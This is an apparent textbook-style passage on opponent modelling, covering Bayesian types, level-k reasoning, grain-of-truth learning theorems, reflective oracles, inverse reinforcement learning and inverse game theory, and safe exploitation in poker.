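The incumbent in this game moves last, so it doesn't need to know what the entrant believes. But suppose it must decide in advance whether to lease extra delivery vans, which will pay for themselves only if the entrant enters. The incumbent then has to estimate the chance of entry, which depends on what the entrant believes about the incumbent.

Harsanyi's types can handle this because they include what players know as well as what they want. In his own example of two competing firms, one chance event sets each firm's costs and finances, and therefore its utility function. Another sets how much the firm finds out about its rival. In the entry game, suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the entrant has seen leaked accounts that reveal the incumbent's type. If the leak is independent of the type, the common prior is:

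| | Entrant has seen the accounts | Entrant has not seen them |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting incumbent | 10% | 30% |
| Accommodating incumbent | 15% | 45% |

The entrant stays out only if it has seen accounts showing that the incumbent is a fighting type. A fighting incumbent therefore expects entry with probability 30/40, or 75%, while an accommodating incumbent is certain of entry. An entrant that hasn't seen the accounts thinks there is a 40% chance that the incumbent expects entry with probability 75%, and a 60% chance that the incumbent is certain of entry. The firms can calculate beliefs at every further level from the same four numbers.

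However, the firms have to agree on those numbers. If neither firm has any private information about next year's demand, but one expects a boom with probability 70% and the other with probability 30%, no single lottery can account for both beliefs. Harsanyi called such beliefs inconsistent and extended the theory to cover them, but most of it assumes a common prior.

A short list of types also leaves out most of the beliefs a player could have. The incumbent might suspect a leak that never happened, and the entrant might or might not know about this suspicion. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that one space of types can include every hierarchy of beliefs whose levels don't contradict each other. Zamir (2008), in *Bayesian Games*, calls it the universal belief space. Each type in it specifies probabilities for the unknown facts, such as utility functions, and for the other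 players' types in the same space. Harsanyi's approach can therefore represent any coherent set of beliefs in principle, but the space is infinite, so it is more useful for proving theorems than for choosing a move.

Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced a more practical version, the interactive POMDP, in 2005. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that can't see the full state of its surroundings and keeps probabilities over what that state might be, such as a robot estimating its position from noisy sensors. In an interactive POMDP, the state also includes models of the other agents, so the robot has probabilities over what another robot wants and believes. An agent at level $k$ assumes that the others reason at level $k-1$. Li and colleagues explain that a program can therefore solve the levels from the bottom up, treating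 the other agent at each step as part of the environment. The other agent's beliefs change as it makes observations, but Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi keep its utility function fixed.

Psychologists and economists also use finite levels to describe how people reason. In one well-known game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average can't exceed 100, so a guess above 67 makes no sense. If everyone realises this, guesses above 44 make no sense either, and so on down to 0, which is the only equilibrium. But people playing for the first time rarely all choose 0. In level-k models, a level-0 player picks at random and averages 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and guesses 33, a level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22, and so on.

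Cognitive hierarchy models change one of these assumptions by having a player at level $k$ expect a mixture of all lower levels, in proportions that follow a Poisson distribution. If the average level is 1.5, the depth of human reasoning that Albrecht and Stone cite, there are 1.5 level-1 players for every level-0 player. A level-2 player then expects an average guess of $0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 33.3 = 40$ and guesses 27. Level-3 players guess 24. In a large group with these proportions, the winning number would be about 22, and a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would lose.

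Everyone in this game wants the same thing, and they all know it. A modeller who knows the others' goals can still predict their guesses badly by misjudging how far ahead they think. The usual assumptions behind equilibrium play are that both players have unlimited computing power and that each knows which equilibrium the other will choose. Li and colleagues therefore call these assumptions "opponent models in disguise".

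### Learning to predict a rational opponent

Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes do without these assumptions by learning from each other's moves. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeat the same game forever and see every move. Each player knows their own payoffs and starts with probabilities over the strategies the others might be using for the whole series of games. The players update these probabilities by Bayes' rule and always play a best response to them. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others are really using, a condition they call a "grain of truth", the players eventually predict each other accurately and their play comes to resemble an equilibrium.

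The grain can be very small. Suppose a player initially gives the opponent's true strategy a probability of one in a thousand. If that strategy predicts every move correctly, and every alternative gives each move a probability of one half, then after ten moves the odds on the true strategy have risen by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. It is now slightly more likely than all the alternatives together. The condition rules out the failure that Albrecht and Stone warned of, because the right model is among the candidates.

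Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes that payoffs stay the same from round to round, but it doesn't require players to work out what the others want. Players learn the others' strategies directly by observing their play. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that knowing the others' payoffs wouldn't help, because the players don't assume that the others choose optimally.

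Beliefs that meet the condition are hard to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a case where it is easy. In each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some particular round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. A patient player who is sure that the other will first defect in round 10 does best to start defecting in round 9. That is also one of the strategies the players consider possible, so each player's beliefs include what the other actually does. But if they also consider tit-for-tat possible, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be among those strategies.

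Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this problem is common. No player can learn to predict every possible strategy, because for any prediction method, some opponent always takes an action that the method rates as less likely. A player's beliefs can therefore cover only some strategies. Nachbar required this set of strategies to be reasonably broad. For example, if it includes a strategy, it should also include the same strategy with the action names swapped, and it should treat both players alike. He proved that in many games, players with such beliefs will each choose a strategy that the other was certain they would not play.

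Matching pennies shows why. Each player shows heads or tails, and Player 1 wins if the coins match and Player 2 wins if they differ. If Player 1's strategy doesn't involve chance, Player 2 can win every round with a strategy that is hardly more complicated, by working out what Player 1 will show and showing the opposite. If Player 1's beliefs allowed her to learn to predict this strategy, she would notice that she was losing and change what she did, so her original strategy could not have been a best response. Her strategy can be a best response only if she is convinced that Player 2 won't use the strategy that beats it. But an open-minded selection of strategies that includes hers would also include the one that beats it.

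Nachbar's 1996 working paper explains that mixing strategies at random doesn't solve the problem, because a mixture can be a best response only if each strategy in it is one. If both players consider only strategies that depend on the last five moves, the best response to these beliefs requires a longer memory, so the opponent has ruled it out. Both players in Nachbar's theorem know all the payoffs, which never change, so hidden or changing goals don't explain their failure to predict each other.

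The theorem doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better in any single round whatever the other player does. Nachbar claims only that nobody can rule out a failure to learn, not that it is likely. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's learning requirement is too strong. Players need to be able to learn only the strategies that would be optimal for their opponents, and this is possible in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, in which players benefit from matching each other.

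### When tastes are private

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, assumed that the players don't know each other's payoffs, but put no restrictions on their beliefs or methods of learning. In their version of matching pennies, A and B play for snacks. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Before the first game, chance determines how much each player likes each outcome, and these tastes then stay fixed.

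Suppose A has good reason to predict that B will show tails. A then shows tails to match. If B is good at predicting A, B expects this and shows heads, so A's prediction was wrong. Both players can be right only if at least one of them is choosing at random. But a rational player does that only if both options are worth exactly the same to them. Foster and Young give the example of a B who expects heads from A with probability 0.127. B will choose at random only if

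$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy shake})$$

B's tastes could be any numbers within a range, but at any point in the series there are only finitely many predictions B could have reached, so the chance that B's tastes satisfy the equation exactly is zero. Both players therefore almost always have a definite favourite, which means at least one predicts badly. Foster and Young prove that a similar problem arises when players care about future rounds, and that bad predictions then continue for "a positive fraction of the time" however the players learn.

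This is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer, who applied their theorem to players who are uncertain of each other's payoffs and start in a Bayesian equilibrium, because they assumed a finite list of types. Each possible opponent then has a positive probability, so the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. When tastes vary continuously, each exact set of tastes has a probability of zero. A player may be right that half of the opponents who could have produced this history would now show heads, even though the actual opponent is certain to show tails.

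Foster and Young's players have stable utility functions, so stable preferences are not enough to make an agent predictable from its behaviour. However, the argument depends on very strict rationality, since a player who values heads a millionth more than tails must always choose heads. An outside observer may also not notice that the players are failing to predict each other. Foster and Young note that when players use fictitious play in matching pennies, their frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium even if neither player ever learns to predict the other's next move.

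### Programs that predict each other and themselves

If two computer programs each try to predict the other by simulating it, neither simulation ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) adds that a procedure for predicting any program would lead to a contradiction, because a program could use the procedure to predict its own output and then return the opposite.

The paper's solution is an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can ask it whether another program, which may also consult the oracle, returns 1 with a probability greater than some number $p$. The oracle answers correctly when the probability is higher or lower than $p$, but can answer at random when it is exactly $p$. Suppose a program asks whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would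 always be wrong. If it tosses a fair coin, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Returning 1 half the time is also the equilibrium strategy for matching pennies.

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a set of strategies that contains every strategy an ordinary computer program can carry out, as well as best responses to beliefs about the strategies in the set. Players who give every strategy in the set some probability therefore have a grain of truth in their beliefs, meaning that each gives some probability to the strategy the other actually uses. No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but they showed that a program can approximate one more and more closely, though it can never determine how close the approximation is.

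They concentrated on players who don't know the rules of the game either. Such players may never learn them, because they may avoid a move that looks dangerous and so never find out what it does. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The player picks one theory of the game and its opponents at random, according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that theory were true, and then picks again. If all the players do this, they converge on approximately best responses to each other. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 team, write that the earlier work had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. They provide the proof for players whose payoffs are fixed and can be calculated by a computer.

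Their result is compatible with the impossibility theorems because it drops some of the theorems' assumptions. Nachbar required the set of strategies to include a deterministic counterpart of every strategy that uses chance. The new set doesn't meet this requirement, because some of its strategies use the oracle's coin tosses to differ from every deterministic program at some point. Foster and Young let payoffs be any real numbers in a range, which gives uncountably many possibilities, whereas the new set has only countably many strategies because there are only countably many programs. The oracle's random answers also affect the players' beliefs enough to make the two options in matching pennies exactly equal in value.

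All the players must consult the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. They speculate that it might make sense for members of a common culture. The theorem shows that consistent mutual prediction is possible, but it gives little reason to expect it from strangers who lack some such connection.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to agents that are uncertain about their own behaviour. A conventional learning agent treats its strategy as separate from the world it predicts. The paper's "embedded" agents consider theories of a universe that includes themselves, and predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent's own choices then become evidence about similar agents, such as other copies of the same AI model.

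This changes what the agent does in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent assigns probability $q$ to a near-copy making the same choice as it does. With the payoffs above, it expects $2q$ if it cooperates and $q + 3(1-q) = 3 - 2q$ if it defects, so it cooperates if $q$ is greater than three quarters. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, the agent should defect, because it does not control the other agent's choice and defecting earns one point more either way.

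Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's strategy is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are. They use reflective oracles to construct agents that meet the condition. These agents favour simple theories, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents, so they expect some similarity from the beginning. This expectation can hurt them if it is wrong, because an agent that overestimates $q$ will cooperate with one that defects. In the theory, the other agents can learn and change during play, as long as some hypothesis describes how they do so, but the embedded agent's own objective, to maximise its reward, stays fixed.

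## Inferring objectives from observed play

In Harsanyi's games and in the Spades experiments, the modeller starts with a list of goals that the other player might have. Often no such list exists, and the modeller has to infer a utility function from the player's choices. This is possible only if some utility function fits the choices, which economists learned how to check in the 1960s.

### A consistency test for choices

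In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed that a shopper's purchases reveal her preferences. If she buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she shows that she prefers the first. Suppose a shopper spends $10 a week on tea and coffee:

| Week | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Purchase | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 teas, 4 coffees | $8 |
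| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 teas, 2 coffees | $8 |

Each week she could have bought the other week's basket and kept $2. Her first purchase therefore suggests she prefers week 1's basket, while her second suggests she prefers week 2's. No utility function that increases with the amounts of tea and coffee can produce both purchases. If she had bought the baskets in the opposite order with a budget of $8 a week, her choices would not conflict, because the other basket would have cost $10 each time.

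The full test also looks for longer loops, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases passes this test exactly when a continuous, increasing and concave utility function could have produced all of them. ("Concave" means that extra units add less and less.) His theorem also gives a way to build the function. The modeller looks for a utility $u_i$ for each basket $x_i$, and a positive weight $w_i$ for each week, such that for every pair of weeks

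$$u_i - u_j \le w_j \, p_j \cdot (x_i - x_j)$$

The right-hand side is the extra cost of basket $i$ over basket $j$ at week $j$'s prices $p_j$, multiplied by the weight. For the purchases in the table, the two inequalities are $u_1 - u_2 \le -2w_2$ and $u_2 - u_1 \le -2w_1$. Adding them gives $0 \le -2(w_1 + w_2)$, which is impossible with positive weights. If the baskets were swapped between the two weeks, both right-hand sides would be positive, and many pairs of utilities would satisfy the inequalities. The theorem requires the utility function to be increasing because a constant function would fit any purchases.

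The test requires stable preferences as well as sensible ones. A shopper who stopped liking coffee between the two weeks would fail it, even if each purchase suited her tastes at the time. The economist Murray Rothbard objected to revealed preference on these grounds, because changing one's mind is not irrational.

Passing the test doesn't show that tastes stayed the same, either. If prices hold steady and the shopper's budget rises from $10 to $20, she passes whatever she spends the $20 on, even if her tastes have completely reversed, because she couldn't have afforded the new basket before.

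### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it a reward function and letting it find a strategy that earns a high total reward. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for the reverse problem, inferring a reward function from an observed strategy. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), the first methods picked the reward function under which the observed strategy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Researchers often prefer inferring the reward function to copying the strategy directly when they want a program to outperform the person it learned from.

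Like revealed preference, inverse reinforcement learning allows trivial answers, since a reward of zero for everything makes every strategy optimal. Some of the ambiguity about rewards, such as their scale, is harmless. Observing an optimal agent in enough different environments can remove much of the rest.

Objectives are harder to infer in games, because each player's choice depends on what the others do. Suppose a driver gains 1 by speeding on an empty road and loses 4 if the police are there. A patrol costs the police 1, and catching a speeder is worth 4 to them. In equilibrium, the driver speeds a quarter of the time, so the police gain nothing on average from a patrol ($0.25 \times 4 - 1 = 0$). The police patrol a fifth of the time, so the driver gains nothing on average from speeding ($0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 4 = 0$). If the driver's loss rises from 4 to 9, the police patrol a tenth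 of the time, but the driver still speeds a quarter of the time. The speeding rate depends on the police's payoffs, so a modeller who observes only that rate learns nothing about the driver's payoffs.

### The quantal response model

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced a model in 1995 that makes this problem easier by letting players make mistakes. In the quantal response model, the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its utility:

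$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda u(k)}}$$

The rationality parameter $\lambda$ measures how reliably the player chooses the better option. When it is 0, all options are equally likely, and as it grows, the player comes closer to a best response. In a game, $u(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ given the other players' strategies. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player responds to the others in this way.

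If we divide the probability of option A by that of option B, the sums at the bottom cancel and leave $e^{\lambda u(A)} / e^{\lambda u(B)}$. Taking the logarithm gives

$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \lambda \, [u(A) - u(B)]$$

Suppose an agent chooses A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time. The ratio is 2.7 and its natural logarithm is about 1. A utility difference of 1 with a rationality parameter of 1 fits these choices, and a difference of 0.5 with a parameter of 2 fits them equally well.

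The agent's mistakes make the estimate possible, because a perfect maximiser would choose A every time, whether it preferred A slightly or overwhelmingly. Mistakes also help in the speeding game, because a driver who responds in this noisy way would speed less often if the loss were larger.

### When play determines the payoffs

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, worked out when this kind of play is enough to recover the payoffs of a two-player zero-sum game. Player 1 has $m$ actions and uses them with frequencies $\mu$, and Player 2 has $n$ actions with frequencies $\nu$. If $Q(a,b)$ is Player 1's payoff, comparing each of Player 1's actions with action 1 gives

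$$\ln \frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(1)} = \lambda \sum_b \nu(b)\,[Q(a,b) - Q(1,b)]$$

Player 1 provides $m - 1$ equations like this, and Player 2 provides $n - 1$. In a game of four actions against six, that makes 8 equations for 24 unknown payoffs, which is far too few. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the payoffs depend on a smaller number of known features, $d$, each with an unknown weight. In a price war, the features might be profit and market share. The equations then become

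$$X\theta = \frac{y}{\lambda}$$

where $\theta$ is the list of weights, $y$ contains the log-ratios, and each row of $X$ shows how an action's expected features differ from those of action 1. The weights have a unique solution if and only if

$$\text{rank}(X) = d$$

In words, the observed play must provide as many independent equations as there are weights. This fails, for example, when the payoff includes a fixed entry fee. The fee changes the payoff by the same amount whatever the players do, so it adds a column of zeros to $X$, and no amount of data will reveal its weight.

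When the condition fails, the method returns a set of possible payoffs instead of a single estimate. Liao and colleagues tested both cases on simulated games, with between 1,000 and a million observations and a known rationality parameter. In a two-weight game that met the condition, the estimates approached the true payoffs, with an error roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ observations. In a six-weight game that did not meet it, the estimated payoffs could stay wrong with any amount of data, but the strategies calculated from them still approached the players' true strategies.

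Predicting play was also easier than inferring rewards in a longer game, in which the players moved between four situations over six steps. Increasing the number of samples from 10,000 to 100,000 reduced the error in predicted play by about two-thirds and the error in the inferred rewards by about 40%.

A modeller who will only ever see the same game can use incorrect payoffs as long as they predict play correctly. However, Liao and colleagues also propose using recovered rewards to simulate other market conditions, and payoffs that predict the same play in one game can predict different play in another. For example, the entry fee does not affect how people play when they have to take part, but it could determine whether they take part when participation is optional.

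### Unknown rationality and imperfect play

In practice, the modeller usually doesn't know the rationality parameter. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) built on an earlier conference version of Liao and colleagues' paper and tried to estimate the parameter and the weights together. This is difficult because only their product affects behaviour, so a careful player with little at stake and a careless player with a lot at stake can make identical choices.

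Their solution requires the modeller to know the overall size of the weights, measured as the length of the vector $\theta$. Given that, they proved that the data determine both unknowns if and only if the rank condition holds and the players do not choose all their actions equally often. They tested the method on simulated games with ten actions per player, five weights and 10,000 observations. The true rationality parameter was 0.5 and the true weight vector had length 1. (They report its reciprocal, called the temperature, which was 2.)

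| Rationality parameter used | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Estimated from the data | 0.12 |
| Correct value, 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Too high, 1 | 0.50 |
| Too low, 0.25 | 1.04 |

A mistake of scale would produce almost exactly these errors. Doubling the rationality parameter halves the estimated weights, so the error for a weight vector of length 1 is 0.5. Halving the parameter doubles the weights, so the error is 1. The relative sizes of the weights hardly change. The new method seems to do slightly better than the old one does with the correct parameter, but it was given the true length of the weight vector.

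Virk and colleagues also gave their method wrong lengths, ranging from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. The estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights remained accurate. So the method recovers the relative importance of features to the players, but the modeller must supply the scale.

For a single agent, being unable to separate the scale of utility from the rationality parameter matters little, because that scale is arbitrary. It matters more in comparisons. If an agent used to choose A over B 73% of the time and now does so 88% of the time, the log-ratio of the two choice probabilities has risen from about 1 to about 2. The agent may care twice as much about the difference between A and B, or its rationality parameter may have doubled, and its choices between A and B are not enough to tell which.

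Players may also miss the equilibrium, and observers may record their actions inaccurately. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, judge a candidate utility function by how much the players could have gained by acting differently:

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_i \max_{x_i} \big[ U_i(x_i, \hat{x}_{-i}; \theta) - U_i(\hat{x}; \theta) \big]$$

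Here $\hat{x}$ is what the players did, and $\hat{x}_{-i}$ is what everyone except player $i$ did. If one firm could have earned 3 more by changing its own output, and another 1 more, the loss is 4. The method picks the weights with the lowest average loss. Setting all the weights to zero would make the loss zero, so Feik and colleagues rule this out by fixing the scale, for example by making the weights sum to 1.

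Feik and colleagues compared this method with an older one that considers only whether small changes in each player's action would have benefited that player. In the test, 20 simulated firms decided how much to supply to 7 markets, where prices fell as supply rose. Across 50 such games, both methods predicted new equilibria almost perfectly when the data were nearly exact. Once random errors exceeded about 5% of the true quantities, the older method's predictions deteriorated sharply, while the new method's got worse gradually. Adding more noisy observations even made the older method worse. Feik and colleagues explain that the older method can reconcile contradictory observations by assuming that the firms' incentives hardly change with output. The errors in this test were random, so it doesn't show how the new method would handle a firm that always produces too much.

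A modeller can also be wrong about the kind of equilibrium the players have reached. Drivers at a traffic light all respond to the same signal, so their choices are correlated. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium if nobody can gain by ignoring the signal. In *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) compared an estimator that assumes a correlated equilibrium with one that assumes each player makes a noisy best response to the other's last move.

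The first test used a game of chicken, in which two players each choose to go or wait, with data generated from a correlated equilibrium. After 2,000 rounds, the average error in the weights was 0.084 for the first estimator and 0.131 for the second. Neither error is small, since the true weights ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. With 1,000 rounds, the second estimator's error was 0.433, and its estimates of the players' rationality parameters rose from 0.5 to 2.

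In simulated traffic, where a signal told each driver what to do, the correlated-equilibrium estimator predicted 86.4% of actions correctly. An older method that also assumes a correlated equilibrium predicted only 41.8%, so assuming the right kind of equilibrium isn't enough to predict actions accurately. Without the signal, neither method fitted the drivers' behaviour well. The noisy-response estimator predicted 72.6% of actions, whether Aguirre Salazar and colleagues estimated the rationality parameters or set them to 1, but estimating them improved the match with how often each combination of actions occurred.

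### Goals and decision rules

Every method so far makes a strong assumption about how players turn goals into actions. The quantal response model describes this step with a single free number, the rationality parameter. But people's mistakes are partly systematic. They procrastinate, for example, and fear losses more than they value equal gains. A modeller might therefore hope to learn people's decision rules from the same data as their goals.

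Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is impossible to infer an agent's objectives from its observed play without further assumptions. They describe an agent as a reward function $R$ combined with a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a strategy. A pair fits the agent's strategy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce $\pi$.

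The usual remedy when too many theories fit is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. They then construct three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour. Applied to a driver who turns left on her way to work at the hospital, they are:

- She wants nothing, and her planner makes her turn left regardless.
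- She wants to turn left at that junction for its own sake, and always does what she most wants at that moment.
- She hates turning left there, and always does what she most hates at that moment.

A program for any of these absurd explanations needs only a description of what the driver does and a few extra instructions. No explanation that fits her behaviour can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function reproduces that description. The absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as possible. A sensible explanation, in which the driver wants to get to work but tends to leave late and misjudge the traffic, also has to specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer.

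Even a sensible explanation has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner pursue the opposite of the rewards it is given, the driver behaves the same way and the program is barely longer. The quantal response model has the same symmetry. Choosing A 73% of the time and B 27% also fits a utility difference of −1 with a rationality parameter of −1, which describes an agent that prefers B but usually picks the option it likes less. Researchers rule this out by requiring the parameter to be positive.

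The consequences could be serious for a program meant to help someone based on their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about how far a strategy can fall short of the best possible one. If the worst possible shortfall is 100 points, then whatever the program does, it will fall at least 50 points short under at least one reward function. Every reward function fits the person's behaviour with some planner, so observing the person can't rule that reward function out.

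One weakness of the argument is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and reply that any reasonable language can express their constructions briefly, but they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable, so they call their main propositions "semi-formal".

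Other researchers have tried to narrow down the planner. Some treat people as making the best use of limited time and memory, which makes many apparent biases sensible shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this approach seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. In 2015, Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as overvaluing immediate rewards. This can work when the model includes the right biases, but someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions "normative assumptions" and accept that they are necessary. They suggest that people already share many of them, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

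The argument matters less to a modeller who only wants to predict an opponent's next move. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the modeller already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so all the explanations that fit make the same predictions. But a real modeller has seen the agent in only some situations, and explanations that fit those can predict different behaviour in others. If the road on the left closed, a driver who wanted to reach the hospital would look for a detour, but one who just liked turning left there might not.

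### When preferences change partway through the data

Most of these methods combine all the observations into a single estimate. Liao and colleagues and Virk and colleagues, for example, assume that every observation comes from the same equilibrium. Suppose instead that an agent makes 100 choices between A and B. It chooses A 88% of the time in the first half, and 12% of the time in the second half because its preferences have reversed. With a rationality parameter of 1, the utility difference between A and B was 2 at first and −2 afterwards. Over the whole record the agent chose each option 50 times, so

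$$\ln \frac{0.5}{0.5} = 0$$

The modeller concludes that the agent is indifferent, although it never was. A modeller who was certain that the agent preferred A would instead infer a rationality parameter of 0, meaning that the agent was choosing at random. Both would predict that the agent will choose A half the time from then on, but it will choose A only 12% of the time.

If the change comes three-quarters of the way through the record, the agent chooses A 69% of the time overall. The estimated utility difference is then 0.8, so the modeller expects the agent to keep choosing A more often than not. A longer record from before the change makes the estimate worse, and its sign doesn't change until the agent has spent as long with its new preferences as with its old ones.

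The problem is visible in the order of the choices but not in the pooled estimate, because every percentage between 0 and 100 fits some utility difference. With 44 choices of A in the first 50 and 6 in the second 50, this exact sequence is about $10^{14}$ times as probable under a model with separate preferences for each half as under a model of an indifferent agent. But the modeller has to think of splitting the data. A split will also nearly always improve the fit a little even when the preferences haven't changed, so methods that detect changes during play have to allow for that improvement.

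In a game, a player's choices can also reverse because the opponent's did. For example, a player with a rationality parameter of 2 plays matching pennies, gaining 1 if the coins match and losing 1 if they don't. If the opponent shows heads 75% of the time, heads is worth 0.5 to the player on average and tails −0.5, so the log-ratio is 2 and the player shows heads 88% of the time. If the opponent later switches to 25% heads, the player shows heads only 12% of the time, even though the player still wants to match the coins.

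Pooling the data from this game hides both changes, because each player shows heads half the time overall. They would also play this way in equilibrium, and the log-ratios would be 0 however much they cared about winning. To infer what a player wants, the modeller has to compare the player's choices with what the opponent was doing at the time. Even then, the estimate depends on the player choosing moves for their payoff in the game, not to mislead the modeller.

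## Acting on an estimate in poker and negotiation

A best response to an estimate of another player's behaviour usually commits the modeller to a single action. A small error in the estimate, or a change in how the opponent plays, can then turn a small profit into a large loss.

### How much a strategy can lose

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each. A modeller who always plays paper gains $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$ a round on average. If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the modeller loses 1 a round, as much as it gained in ten rounds before.

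A strategy's exploitability is the amount it can lose, relative to equilibrium play, against an opponent who knows it. Equilibrium play averages 0 in this game, so always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, while choosing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. If the modeller expects the opponent either to carry on as before or to switch to scissors, always playing paper is worthwhile only if the chance that the opponent carries on is above 10/11, or about 91%. In the earlier example of opponent-model search, 29% confidence was enough because the possible gain was larger than the possible loss.

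In 2007 Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The modeller supposes that the opponent follows the estimate with probability $p$, and otherwise does whatever hurts the modeller most. The modeller then plays an equilibrium strategy for this modified game. Against the opponent above, the answer depends on $p$ as follows:

| Confidence in the estimate ($p$) | Modeller's strategy | Profit if the estimate is right | Exploitability |
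|---|---|---|---|
| Below 83% | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 83% to 95% | Paper two-thirds, rock one-third | 0.067 | 0.33 |
| Above 95% | Always paper | 0.1 | 1 |

The middle strategy keeps two-thirds of the profit with a third of the risk, because rock beats the scissors an opponent would play against paper. A related method, the ε-safe best response, limits exploitability directly, and a limit of one-third gives the same mixture. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) notes that both methods apply only to two-player zero-sum games.

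In 2012 Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm looked for ways to exploit an opponent without risking a worse average result than equilibrium play guarantees. In their approach, called safe exploitation, the player keeps a running total of what the opponent's mistakes have given away and never risks more than that. The total must exclude luck, so winning a round because a random move happened to be right adds nothing to it.

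In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player using the equilibrium strategy has no expected gains to risk, because every move averages 0 points against that strategy, even if the opponent always plays rock. Suppose the game had a fourth move, pebble, that lost to the other three. An opponent who played pebble would give the equilibrium player 1 point, which the player could then risk by playing paper for a round. If the opponent answered with scissors, the total would return to 0, and the player would have lost nothing compared with equilibrium play. Poker has many mistakes like playing pebble, such as folding a hand that can't lose.

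### Modelling an opponent whose cards stay hidden

A poker player can usually assume that the opponent wants to win as many chips as possible. The payoffs are therefore known, and the player has to estimate the opponent's strategy.

The best-known poker programs mostly did not estimate their opponents' strategies. Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Both computed approximate equilibrium strategies by playing against themselves, then improved on them by searching during play. In a two-player game, this left Libratus's opponents little to exploit. Pluribus did not have the same protection against several opponents at once, but it still won. Estimating the professionals' strategies would also have been hard, because no-limit hold'em has so many possible situations that even a long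 match provides little evidence about most of them.

Poker players also often don't see what their opponents held. An opponent who folds keeps the cards hidden, so the modeller can't simply count how often the opponent folds a particular hand.

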